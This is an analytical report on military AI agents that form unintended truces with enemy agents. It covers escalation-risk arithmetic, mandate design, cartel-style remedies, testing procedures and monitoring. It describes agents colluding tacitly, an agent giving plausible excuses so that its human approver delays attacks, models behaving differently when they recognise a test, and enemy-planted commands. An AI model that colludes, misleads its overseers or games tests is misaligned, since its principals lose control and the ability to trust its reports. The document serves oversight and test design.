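| **Agents exploit a quiet enemy** | Fighting that continues but may stay limited | A spiral with no truce before it |

Soldiers in the trenches sometimes answered one grenade with three, which would make k equal to 3, but they could also let a quarrel die down. Agents would need something in their mandates or training to make them let it die down too. On the river, ammunition and reloading would limit a spiral of retaliation. Cyber agents have fewer such limits. In an essay, SIPRI describes how the attacking and defending agents of two states might each learn that aggression works best, and warns that interacting agents could start to collude.

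### What a violent end does to the total risk

A truce can lower the risk on every quiet night and still raise the total if it ends badly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each turn of open fighting carries a 2 per cent chance of major escalation, such as a strike on a capital city. The chance of at least one major escalation in 30 turns is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45, or 45 per cent.

If a truce lowers the risk to 0.5 per cent a turn, the total falls to

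1 − 0.995³⁰ = 0.14, or 14 per cent.

Now let r be the chance that the end of the truce itself causes a major escalation, if none has happened before. The total becomes 1 − 0.995³⁰ × (1 − r), which reaches 45 per cent when

r = 1 − (0.98³⁰ / 0.995³⁰) = 0.37.

The truce therefore lowers the total risk unless its collapse adds more than about a 37 per cent chance of escalation. If the truce has only a 50 per cent chance of collapsing, a collapse would have to cause major escalation about 73 per cent of the time to cancel the benefit.

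The threshold depends heavily on how long the truce lasts:

| Length | Risk with open fighting | Risk during the truce | Rupture risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 18% | 5% | 14% |
| 30 turns | 45% | 14% | 37% |
| 100 turns | 87% | 39% | 78% |

A longer truce can make up for a more dangerous ending, because it prevents more nights of fighting. But the ending may also become more dangerous with time, as guns move forward and both governments grow used to the quiet. The threshold also depends on how much the truce lowers the risk each turn. If it lowered the risk only from 2 to 1.5 per cent, the threshold over 30 turns would fall from 37 to 14 per cent.

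The calculation assumes that the fighting would otherwise have continued for all 30 turns. If the two governments could have ordered a ceasefire, that would be the better comparison, and it would probably be less likely than the truce to end by accident. The calculation also counts only escalation. West could lose its northern offensive to a truce that made a wider war less likely, and a government might reasonably refuse that exchange.

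### Questions for an assessor

Anyone who finds such a truce should answer these questions before calling it good or bad:

- What would have happened without it? Heavy fighting, light skirmishing and an ordered ceasefire give very different answers.
- How much has it lowered the risk of escalation each turn? Past incidents on the same front are the best guide, though there may be few of them.
- Who is gaining while it lasts? Troop movements, fortifications and supplies all matter, because a truce that shifts the balance gives somebody a reason to end it.
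- Do the leaders on each side know that the agents are causing the quiet, and what have they concluded if they don't?
- What could end it, and how large would the agents' first replies be?
- Which allies or other countries have made plans that depend on the attacks the agent has stopped making?

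## Setting limits before the agents are used

By the time the western government has judged the truce on the river, the enemy brigades have gone north and the government cannot bring them back. It has more influence beforehand, when it writes the mandate, chooses the model and decides which moves a person must approve. No army has published a test of whether such choices prevent unintended agreements, so the evidence comes from game theory, pricing experiments, competition law and official rules on autonomous weapons. The figures in the river example are again invented.

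### Writing the mandate

The western mandate rewarded the agent for holding ground and saving soldiers, but omitted the objective concerning the brigades. A better mandate would state that objective, how long the orders last, which kinds of restraint the agent may use and when it must report.

| Clause | What West could write | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keep at least four enemy brigades on the river, hold the ground and limit losses | Somebody has to count the brigades, and more soldiers will die than on a quiet front |
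| Duration | The mandate lapses after seven days unless the general staff renews it | Staff time, and a risk of rash attacks on the last day |
| Permitted restraint | Hold fire to protect civilians, recover the wounded or save ammunition, but for no more than two nights merely because the enemy is holding | The agent may end a lull that its government would have welcomed |
| Reporting | Report each morning every planned attack that did not take place, with the reason | More to read, and the reasons may be unreliable |

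The agents' objective should count brigades rather than shells fired. Headquarters in the First World War measured activity, and troops met that measure by shelling the same spot every evening.

If the agent's score stops when its mandate expires on the seventh night, the agent loses no points for a reckless attack that night. GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons late in games with a deadline. The score should therefore include what happens on the river after the mandate expires.

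The clause on restraint is meant to limit only one reason for holding fire, which is that the other side is holding fire too. It can't require an attack whenever the enemy is quiet, because commanders often have other good reasons to hold fire and the laws of war forbid some attacks. Nobody can observe the agent's reason directly, so the agent should have to list the attacks it passed up.

An instruction forbidding understandings with the enemy would be easier to write, but models respond to such instructions unpredictably. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes tests in which pairs of small DeepSeek-R1 agents sold goods in a simulated market. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. When told only to maximise profit, the agents charged $1.67 on average. When also told to avoid collusion, they charged $1.90 and earned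 less. When given a definition of a cartel, they charged $2.07, above the monopoly price, and lost nearly all their extra profit. GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, responded better to the same instructions.

The small agents also kept seeking profit when told to minimise it, charging $1.28 for units that cost $1. A military agent could likewise keep a habit from training despite a mandate to drop it.

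### Replacing a blunt penalty on escalation

Officials who fear escalation might subtract a point from their agent's score for every attack. If both governments do this, their agents can score more by agreeing to a truce than by fighting, even when both governments prefer to fight.

A government could instead forbid particular moves and leave the rest unpenalised. West could require a person's approval for any strike on a city, a nuclear site or a target more than 30 kilometres behind the river, and not penalise the agent for shelling within the sector. The agent would then value ordinary shelling as its government does. However, the enemy may work out which targets are safe, and heavy shelling can itself widen a war.

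Another is to keep the penalty but reward the result that the government wants. In the earlier example with a 1-point penalty, an agent gets 1.5 points a turn when both sides press and 2 when both hold. Suppose West adds a credit of b points for every turn on which its agent attacks. Steady fighting beats complete quiet if

1.5 + b > 2, which means b > 0.5.

West can do this alone, because its agent then does better by pressing every turn than by keeping a full truce, whatever East's mandate contains.

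A partial truce could still survive. If the credit is 0.8, steady fighting gives West's agent 2.3 points a turn. If West's agent instead attacks one night in five and East's agent does not retaliate, West's agent gets 3.8 points for that night and 2 for each of the four quiet ones, an average of 2.36. East's agent averages 1.6 points, compared with 1.5 from steady fighting, so both have reason to accept the arrangement.

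The remedy is to award the credit only if the brigades are still on the river. If one attack in five nights is too little to keep them there, West's agent loses the credit and averages 2.2 points, which makes steady pressure the better choice again. But the agent's score then depends on reconnaissance reports, so whoever writes them must have nothing to gain from the result.

This assumes that West really prefers fighting to quiet. If the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, the same credit could destroy a truce that would have helped both.

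### What a person has to approve

Some moves, such as a strike on a capital or any use of nuclear weapons, need a person's approval because nobody can undo them. Agents also need that approval before making an offer to the enemy or accepting one, since a government may struggle to disown terms its agent has agreed to.

Having a human approve each move would not have prevented the truce on the river. Suppose the western plan calls for 12 attacks in 30 nights. Each evening the agent recommends waiting and gives a sensible reason, such as fog, low ammunition or a supply convoy on the road. The commander agrees each time, and a month passes without an attack. East's agent could similarly move its guns forward 100 metres a night, with a human approving every step.

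Someone therefore has to approve the pattern as well. Once a week, an officer who took no part in the nightly decisions could compare the planned attacks with those that took place, and refer any large shortfall to the general staff. Checking every move more closely is hardly practical, because reviewing 200 proposals a day at two minutes each would take a commander 6 hours and 40 minutes.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *Position: AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, defend human control with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In September 1983, he correctly judged that a computer warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov had an alarm to doubt, but an officer on the river would have to become suspicious because nothing was happening.

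American doctrine may be shifting away from human approval of each move. The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That leaves open whether a decision not to attack counts as critical.

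### Choosing the model

Idowu and colleagues say that agents built on the same model are more likely to settle on the same conspicuous solution without communicating, and they recommend mixing models, training methods and suppliers. The price experiments by Keppo and colleagues give this some support, because mixing different kinds of program did the most to disrupt high prices.

Keppo and colleagues also suggest that authorities reviewing a merger consider whether it would give firms the same planning horizon. A similar concern would arise if allies bought all their command agents from one supplier and copied each other's mandates.

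This advice is hard to follow against an enemy, because West doesn't know East's model or mandate, and either could change within weeks. More seriously, a mismatch that prevents an unwanted truce could also prevent restraint that both governments want. The public gains when sellers fail to coordinate, because they go back to competing, but when armies fail to coordinate, their agents go back to fighting. Two programs that can't interpret each other's behaviour may also classify a harmless move as an attack.

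Diversity is more useful inside one army, where the government controls every agent. West could use models from different suppliers for the agent that directs its guns and the agent that assesses the front, train the two separately, and score the assessor only on accuracy. This would cost more and complicate maintenance, but the two agents would be less likely to withhold the same facts from headquarters.

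An agent trained only against copies of itself may learn to hold back whenever its copy does. Training against a wider range of opponents, including some that exploit a quiet enemy, should weaken that habit. But too many ruthless opponents could produce an agent that treats every lull as a chance to attack.

Adjusting a model's internal activity can also change its behavior, without any change to its instructions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* replayed simulated price games many times from each round to find the 50 moments that most raised later profits and the 50 that most lowered them. It used these moments to derive an adjustment to the model's internal activity, applied as the model wrote. When used to discourage collusion, the adjustment brought the average price down to $1.49, almost the competitive level. The agents colluded more with the adjustment reversed than in any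 of the other tests.

The adjustment still worked, though less well, when only some of the agents had it. This matters because one army could adjust only its own agents. To build an adjustment for war, that army would need a simulated front where it already knew which quiet nights were harmful. Anyone who gained access to the system could also reverse the adjustment.

### Whether the agents may talk to each other

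A ban on messages to the enemy's agents would make explicit bargains about brigades or prisoners harder to reach. It would also close one way for an enemy to plant commands for West's agent to follow. The ban would have made no difference on the river, where the agents never exchanged a message. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may coordinate through the timing or order of their actions when they can't communicate directly.

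The argument against a ban is that after an accident, a message may be the only way to stop a war. Fujimoto and Benz cite AI policy researcher Chris Meserole, who argues that if an AI system caused an accident that looked like aggression, it would be extremely hard to calm the situation. States usually clear up misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on what happened, but an AI model's failure may have no explanation that would convince the other side. Fujimoto and Benz want states to set up communication channels suited to AI before they deploy autonomous weapons.

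A European container shipping case suggests a compromise. The companies had been publicly announcing future price rises, which let each see what the others intended. According to Idowu and colleagues, the European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions but did not fine them.

Two armies could make the same distinction between facts and intentions. Their agents could send each other fixed-form messages about past events, with copies to both headquarters. One such message might say that last night's shell at a given spot was an accident. Messages about future conduct, such as an offer to hold if the other side holds, would have to go through people. A fixed form leaves little room for planted commands, though an enemy could still use it to lie. The agents would also need orders to report accidents, because no model in Payne's tournament told its opponent about one.

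### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

In January 2026, Idowu and colleagues sorted the measures people use against collusion into five groups (sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring, market design and governance) and proposed an AI version of each. Most of these measures assume an authority with power over everyone involved. Enemy states have no common regulator, so a measure is useful on the river only if one government can apply it to its own agents.

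**Sanctions** penalize colluders by more than they gain from colluding. The European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016. An AI agent might instead lose points, tools or access to the system. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs lost points whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

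West could deduct points from its own agent for holding, but a front has no equivalent of a market average for judging how much restraint is too much, and East's agent would face no penalty. Fines also worked poorly on language models in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, where a second agent acting as a warden made little difference. It is also hard to decide which model to punish, because a developer can easily copy or slightly alter a model, and if an army adopts new models every month, the offending one may no longer be in service.

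**Leniency** gives each cartel member a reason to confess before the others do. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee in which a regulator promises to compensate the first pricing program that cuts its price, but only if the others punish it by cutting theirs. Each program then has a reason to cut its price first, so prices fall at once and the regulator never has to pay.

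West could copy this by leaving out of its agent's score any losses from reprisals after the agent breaks a truce. But East's agent has no such promise and would still retaliate, so western soldiers would suffer the losses that the score left out. The agent may also have nothing to confess, because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, an agent can learn to collude without any internal state that corresponds to knowing about it.

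Monitoring works well in electricity markets because regulators can see every company's bids. Neither army can see the other's orders, so each has only half the record. West can still log its agents' messages, actions and changes to memory, and audit these logs at random times so that the agents can't predict the checks.

**Market design** affects whether collusion lasts. Sealed bids, for instance, let a cartel member undercut the others before they can respond. A new competitor can also disrupt collusion. When Free Mobile entered the French market in 2012, the three established operators launched low-cost brands that they had previously held back.

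Nobody designs the conditions on a battlefield, but headquarters can send in a unit that doesn't know about an informal agreement between the opposing forces there. Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents late or partial information about one another, which makes it harder for members of a cartel to enforce their agreement. In a crisis, however, the same uncertainty could lead a government to strike first.

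Governance carries over best, because an army can apply it to itself. The team that tunes an agent should not set the thresholds that trigger an investigation. The army should run simulations and then limited trials before full use, and people should be able to shut the system down. Shutting down West's agent would leave East's running, so West needs a human staff ready to take over forty kilometres of front that night.

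Idowu and colleagues also recommend rotating model versions and overseers. The trench truces survived troop rotation because departing men briefed their replacements, so a new model on the river should not be given its predecessor's notes on when the enemy holds fire. Separating these notes from those on minefields and gun positions would take work, but an army that erased everything would lose knowledge that protects its soldiers.

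### Joint tests and certificates

AI companies mostly test their own agents in isolation. SIPRI points out in its essay on interacting agents that no framework requires or enables them to test how their agents interact. It proposes secure, neutral environments where models from different developers can be tested together, and suggests that the International Telecommunication Union, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help coordinate this. SIPRI also wants behavioural norms for agents, which it calls a social contract. Because the essay is about international security, its proposals apply more directly to the river case than most.

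Enemies are unlikely to bring their real agents and secret mandates to a shared laboratory. They might accept tests of the commercial models those agents are built on, which could show whether two of the models tend to settle into a truce. Finding no such tendency would prove little, because a few lines of instructions can change how a model behaves. It may be more practical for developers to adopt a norm of training their models to tell their own principal before keeping any arrangement with another agent. Developers could do this without knowing which army would buy the model.

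*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* proposes that agents should have to pass a test before they make market decisions. Its principles for such a certificate are fairly specific:

- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train a model to pass them.
- Examiners judge an agent by its prices and profits, and ignore its stated reasons.
- The agent faces copies of itself as well as programs known to collude or to compete.
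- The certificate covers one fixed set of instructions, and any change to them voids it.

An army would struggle with the last of these. It writes new mandates for new operations and may replace its models often, so its certificates would keep lapsing unless it could retest quickly. A front also has no competitive price to serve as a standard. A certificate could still show something narrower, such as whether an agent attacks a quiet enemy when its mandate calls for it.

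The agent might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests before the 2015 scandal. The paper suggests reading the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test.

The United States may soon have a place to run such examinations. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for a roadmap that includes an AI test range for national security. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, steerable and controllable, but Edwards's account does not mention agreements between agents.

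### Limits on what states may deploy

Idowu and colleagues, SIPRI and the certification proposal all discuss unwanted cooperation between agents. The public contents of the official measures on military AI don't mention it.

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, whose last widely published version dates from January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also aims to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks that nobody wanted. The western government has the opposite problem, because its agent failed to make attacks that the government wanted. Edwards reports that the June memorandum ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. That deadline fell in early September, and no new text appears to be public.

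In November 2026, countries met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, and the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the Geneva text.

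Neither account of the conference mentions agreements between agents, and a future treaty might not cover them. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, but an agent that drafts options for a commander may not count as a weapon.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't mention understandings between agents and would not apply to ordinary shelling. Security experts from both countries have called for guardrails on AI in military systems more generally, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

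Any treaty on military agents would also have to deal with verification, the main concern of Fujimoto and Benz. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement shows how an AI model will decide in a crisis. If two states signed an agreement and left the decisions to their own models, neither could be sure that the other's model would comply, even if the other government meant to.

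Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that arms control inspections can expose a country's weaknesses, and that some critics argue treaties don't change the conflicts of interest behind a war. The ban on biological weapons still has no formal system of verification after decades of negotiation, and software is even harder to inspect than a laboratory. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that researchers should develop better tools, and they propose studying limits on the computing power used for military AI, which inspectors could measure. Such limits would probably not prevent unintended truces, because the agents that kept prices high in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* ran on a small, freely available model.

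Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that each state might insist on human control of its enemy's forces. They worry about machines that attack against orders, but they don't discuss ones that hold fire against orders. The suggestion would help with both, because a government could then treat the enemy's restraint as a human decision.

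## Testing the agents and watching them in use

Even a careful mandate relies on a guess about how an agent will behave. Before deployment, the western army can run its agent against many opponents in simulation and see whether truces form. Once the agent is in use on the river, the army can compare its behaviour with what the war plan required. No army has published a test for unintended agreements, so the methods in this section come from simulated crises, cybersecurity experiments, guidance for civilian organisations and cartel detection. The figures for the river are again invented.

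### A procedure for testing

The steps below combine methods from several studies, and nobody has yet tried them together.

1. Fix the mandate and keep it the same for a whole series of games. It should include a task that calls for attacks, such as keeping four brigades on the river, because holding fire reveals little about an agent that had no reason to attack.
2. Play the agent against a copy of itself, a different model and a scripted attacker that presses every turn. Add a scripted opponent that never presses, to see whether the agent attacks when attacking is safe.
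3. Vary the deadline, the wording of the instructions and the language, one at a time.
4. On every turn, record what each side could have gained by pressing.
5. When a game goes quiet, force one side to attack and watch what the other does.
6. Repeat each combination often enough to rule out chance.

The mandate has to stay fixed because changing one side's objective was enough to turn League and Dawson's wargame from peaceful to nuclear. They also found that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control runs and hadn't adequately checked whether chance could explain the results. They warn that games push players to act more than real life does. A simulator may therefore produce fewer truces than a real front would.

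Payne has put his nuclear crisis games online for anyone to download, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. An army could build its simulator from them, but it would need to change the scoring because the games hardly reward a truce. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that such games provide data about the models, not about people. That suits a test of the western agent, but a model playing an eastern general is a poor guide to what a real general would do.

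The wording of the tests needs to vary because small changes can have large effects. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), which tested language models on cybersecurity decisions, reports that presenting the same problem slightly differently could significantly change their choices. Asking an agent to explain itself can also change what it does. In the contest where its side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, it launched them in 93 per cent. An agent that has to explain itself during tests but not at the front may therefore behave quite differently in the two places.

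The prompt should mention the test in some games but not in others. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that all 20 models became less willing to start a war when the prompt mentioned alignment testing, though it does not treat this as proof of deception. The same cue could make an agent hold its fire more often in tests than on the river, and the tester would then overestimate the risk of an unintended truce.

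For the fourth step, the tester needs a standard to compare the agent's choices with. *Structured but Fragile* used the best strategy that game theory could calculate. Suppose that on turn 12 East has taken two guns away for repair, and West's agent would earn 5 points by attacking and 3 by holding. If the agent holds, it passes up 2 points. One such turn means little, but if both agents pass up nearly every chance, something is restraining them. If no chance ever arose, that alone explains why neither side attacked. The tester should also work out what each attack would have been worth to the western government, which may differ from what it was worth to the agent.

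### Forcing one side to attack

A tester can't tell from a quiet game alone whether the agents have an agreement. To find out, the tester saves the game after, say, ten quiet turns and continues it twice from that point. In one version, nobody interferes. In the other, the tester replaces West's next order with an ordinary barrage without warning either agent, then returns control to West's agent. If East's conduct differs consistently between the two versions over many pairs of games, the barrage must be the cause.

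Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did much the same when they forced one electricity producer to pursue immediate profit. British trench raids had a similar effect on real truces.

| East's response to the barrage | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps holding | Passivity, because East holds whatever West does | Did East's agent receive a report of the attack? |
| Answers, then holds again once West stops | Conditional restraint, in a truce that can recover | Does a standing order to return fire explain the answer? |
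| Answers and keeps attacking | Conditional restraint without forgiveness, or a quiet that was about to end | Did East also attack in the version without the barrage? |

The standing order is the main complication, so the tester can remove it from the mandate and play the games again. The tester can also look at what East does beyond firing back. If East's mandate had always called for attacks on a western supply road, but East ignored the road for ten turns and began shelling it after the barrage, then its earlier restraint probably depended on West's restraint.

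In another variation, the tester tells East's agent that West's guns can't fire again before the game ends. If the agent now attacks, the prospect of return fire had been holding it back. If it still doesn't attack, caution or habit is the more likely cause.

Suppose the tester runs 40 pairs of games. East attacks within five turns in 4 of the games without interference and in 34 of the games with a barrage. Without the order to return fire, East still attacks in 30, and in 26 of those it stops soon after West does. These results would be strong evidence that East's restraint was conditional.

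The tester then has to reverse the roles, because there is an agreement only if both agents are holding for this reason. If West's agent does not respond to an eastern barrage, there is no agreement. The same check could settle whether the 40-turn peace between two copies of GPT-5.2 was an agreement.

The same games show whether agents answer each attack with a larger one, which could turn an accident into an escalating conflict.

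### How many games are enough

If truces form in a share p of games, the chance of seeing none in n independent games is (1 − p)ⁿ. By a common convention, testers rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. Suppose an army plays 21 games, as many as in Payne's tournament, and sees no agreement. Setting

(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05

gives p = 0.133, so the army can rule out only rates above about 13 per cent. If truces really formed in one game out of ten, a series of 21 would still miss them 11 per cent of the time.

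| Rate to rule out | Games needed, with no agreement in any |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A tournament like Payne's provides even less evidence about any particular pair of models. Each pair of different models played only six games, and six games without a truce would rule out only truce rates above 39 per cent. The 329 turns don't make up for this, because turns within a game depend on one another.

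Tests need to be repeated even with the model's randomness setting at zero. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that "a single run is not a measurement", because models given the same case five times at that setting gave consistent answers only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time.

The table's figures also depend on the tester recognising every agreement. If the forced attack reveals only 80 per cent of them, ruling out a 1 per cent rate takes 373 games. If one truce turns up, the army needs 473 games with no second one to claim that the rate is below 1 per cent.

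These numbers apply to each combination of conditions. Two kinds of opponent, two deadlines, three wordings and two languages make 24 combinations. At 299 games each, that is 7,176 games. If two agents each make one decision per turn for 40 turns, the games require about 574,000 decisions. This is a large number but feasible, since Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers for their benchmark.

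A smaller plan would spread 299 games at random over the 24 combinations. That could rule out an average rate above 1 per cent, but if a single combination produced a truce in one game out of ten, there would be a 29 per cent chance of missing it. Under either plan, the army would have to repeat the testing for each new model.

### What a clean result cannot certify

If agents play several hundred games without reaching an agreement, that shows only how they behaved in the simulator. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence that others can check.

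The paper is about open-ended wargames, in which players describe their moves in ordinary language and a model may also act as umpire. The models' words then determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. It names five failure modes:

- decision laundering
- adjudication opacity
- role collapse
- escalation-through-adjudication
- failure of strategic imagination

Adjudication means deciding what each move achieves, which is the umpire's job, so at least two of the five concern the umpire. In a test on the river, if an umpire model described every barrage as a disaster, both agents would learn to hold, and the truce would result from those descriptions. A tester can avoid this by using fixed rules to calculate losses and movements.

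According to the position paper, ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in these settings, and the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test agents that influence decisions. The procedure above fits that use. If it produces a truce, the army knows that its mandate and model can lead to one. A test without a truce gives the army only one piece of the evidence it needs for a safety case. For the river, the safety case would have to show that the agent attacks when its mandate requires it, that people would notice within days if it stopped, and that a human staff could take over the front.

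The government must also decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than leaving that to the team that built the agents. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military systems built on general-purpose AI models must meet established risk thresholds, like other defence systems. It accuses AI developers of replacing traditional safety terms with vaguer ones to speed up military use. There is no established threshold for unintended agreements, and the 1 per cent used above is only an example. At that rate, an army with 200 sectors under AI command might have two unintended truces, if each sector behaved like one game.

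### Keeping records on one side of the river

Companies have a related problem when their agents deal with other companies' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) sets out a framework for such cases, which the Australian government commissioned. It distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet in an open environment where nobody is in charge. An organisation has less control over what happens in each situation than in the one before.

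The framework is for civilian use, but armies fit into it fairly easily. Agents within one army belong to the first situation, allies with a joint command resemble the second, and enemies are closest to the third.

Most of the framework's remedies for collusion depend on shared rules. In one of its examples, retailers' agents learn that their competitors follow price rises, and prices settle well above the competitive level. The retailers' contract requires them to report and withdraw agents whose reasoning reveals this. If nobody spots the reasoning, the online marketplace can still notice the matching price rises and suspend the agents. The forces on the river have no equivalent of the marketplace that can see both sides or suspend both agents.

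West does have one advantage over the marketplace. Reid and colleagues note that collusion usually benefits the company whose agent takes part, so the shared rules must force companies to look for it. The western government loses from the truce, so it already has a reason to look. For that it needs more than the agent's own morning report. It should keep:

- the versions of the model and the mandate in use each night, and every change to the agent's memory
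- what the agent knew about the enemy when it made each decision
- every attack that the plan called for, whether it took place, and the reason the agent gave at the time
- who approved or overruled each recommendation, and how long that person took
- an account of enemy fire and movements from a source the agent doesn't control

Software can produce part of this record. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against written rules. Separate monitors check location, the order of past events and the meaning of text, and the system combines their verdicts. Each time it blocks an action, it records which clause the action would have broken.

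Such a system could stop the western agent from offering East terms by message. But it would have nothing to block on a night when neither side attacked, so West also needs an alarm that goes off when a planned attack hasn't happened.

An army should also collect reports of minor incidents. Reid and colleagues say that data on agent failures are scarce because the public mostly hears about dramatic ones and companies worry about their reputations. An officer who notices a three-night lull in fighting and quietly ends it may also be worried about reputation, and units in other sectors would then learn nothing from the incident.

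### Signs borrowed from cartel investigations

Competition authorities use statistical screens to look for prices and bids that would be unlikely if companies were competing. They may look for prices that barely move when costs change, market shares that stay the same for years, or companies that take turns winning contracts. A screen can't prove a cartel exists, but it helps investigators decide where to look. Nobody appears to have tried one on a battlefield, so the military versions below are only suggestions.

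| Sign on the river | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides pass up good chances to attack | Fog, low ammunition, legal limits or late reports | Count only clear nights when the guns had shells and the report arrived in time |
| Losses stay unusually even | Similar forces using similar tactics, or analysts who estimate enemy losses from their own | Compare with nearby sectors, using an independent count |
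| Fire follows a routine | Supply deliveries, shift changes or a default setting in the software | See whether the fire moves when the enemy moves |

To check for the first sign, the analyst can compare how the agent behaves after a night when the other side attacked and after a quiet night. Conditional restraint would look like West's agent attacking on, for example, 70 per cent of nights that follow an eastern attack but only 10 per cent of those that follow a quiet night. But fog lasting several days could produce a similar pattern by keeping both sides quiet together, so the analyst should compare nights with the same weather.

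A rough calculation shows how unlikely the second sign is to arise by chance. Suppose each side's losses are random and independent, and average 20 soldiers a week. The two totals would then be within 2 of each other in about 31 per cent of weeks, and the chance of ten such weeks in a row would be less than 1 in 100,000. Two agents that answered every shell with one shell could easily produce such a run. So could an intelligence officer who lacked good figures for the enemy and assumed that its losses matched West's.

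Routine fire is the easiest of the three to measure. If guessing the same hour and field as yesterday is right for nine barrages out of ten, the enemy can also predict them and stay out of the way.

All three screens will raise false alarms. Suppose 2 of the army's 200 sectors have truces, and a screen finds both but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 198. It will flag about 12 sectors, of which about 10 have no truce. Using several signs together would help, but less than it might seem, because a shortage of shells can produce more than one of them.

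If a truce is complete and neither side has fired for a month, the analyst has no attacks to compare and no routine to detect. The only evidence is the list of planned attacks that didn't happen and whatever the agents do after an accident.

### Responding to a suspected truce

If the weekly review on the river finds that none of the last 12 planned attacks took place, an officer from outside the sector should first confirm that the cause was the agents and not an ordered pause or a shortage of shells. Before anyone updates the agent or asks it about the truce, technicians should copy its model, memory and logs.

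They can then load the copy into a simulator and force an attack there. Doing this at the real front would kill people and could provoke the enemy. But the simulator needs a stand-in for East's agent, so the test can show only whether the restraint on West's side is conditional.

The principals should hear about the suspicion before this work is complete, because brigades can leave the river overnight. The warning should go to both the general staff and the government, and include how long the attacks have been missing, what the enemy has done in the meantime and how certain the evidence is. The government can then decide whether to tell allies who were relying on the shelling.

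If the government wants the pause to continue, it can order the pause itself and offer East a formal ceasefire through diplomats. If it wants the attacks to resume, it can change the mandate or return the sector to human command. Changing the mandate lets the army keep the agent's speed, but the army should test the new wording in the simulator first. Human command is safer when nobody understands why the agent paused, if a trained staff is ready to take over.

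If shelling resumes after a month of silence, East could mistake it for the start of a general offensive. If that mistake could lead to strikes on cities or the use of nuclear weapons, West should warn East before resuming fire. A person should deliver the warning through a military or diplomatic channel and say exactly what will change. They might say that shelling will resume along the river but that West is not preparing an attack across it.

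A warning also gives East's gunners time to take cover, and East's commanders may suspect a trick. West could instead begin with one or two attacks and increase them over a week, giving people on the other side time to see what was happening, but that would delay the pressure on the brigades. In a minor sector with little risk of a wider war, the government might reasonably decide neither to give a warning nor to build up gradually.

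### What monitoring can miss

West can't inspect East's agent. Reid and colleagues consider this a basic difficulty even between companies under contract, because each keeps its own logs and can't see how the other's agent works. An enemy will share less than a contract partner, so while West may establish that its own agent held because East was holding, it can only infer why East's agent held.

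The agents' written reasoning is also uncertain evidence. It affected prices in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, but it can leave out what actually caused a decision. Reid and colleagues say that models reason in readable language today because they learned from human writing, and that further training may make their reasoning less readable. They also warn developers not to train agents against the signals that monitors rely on. If an army rewarded its agent for giving reassuring reasons, those reasons would no longer be useful evidence.

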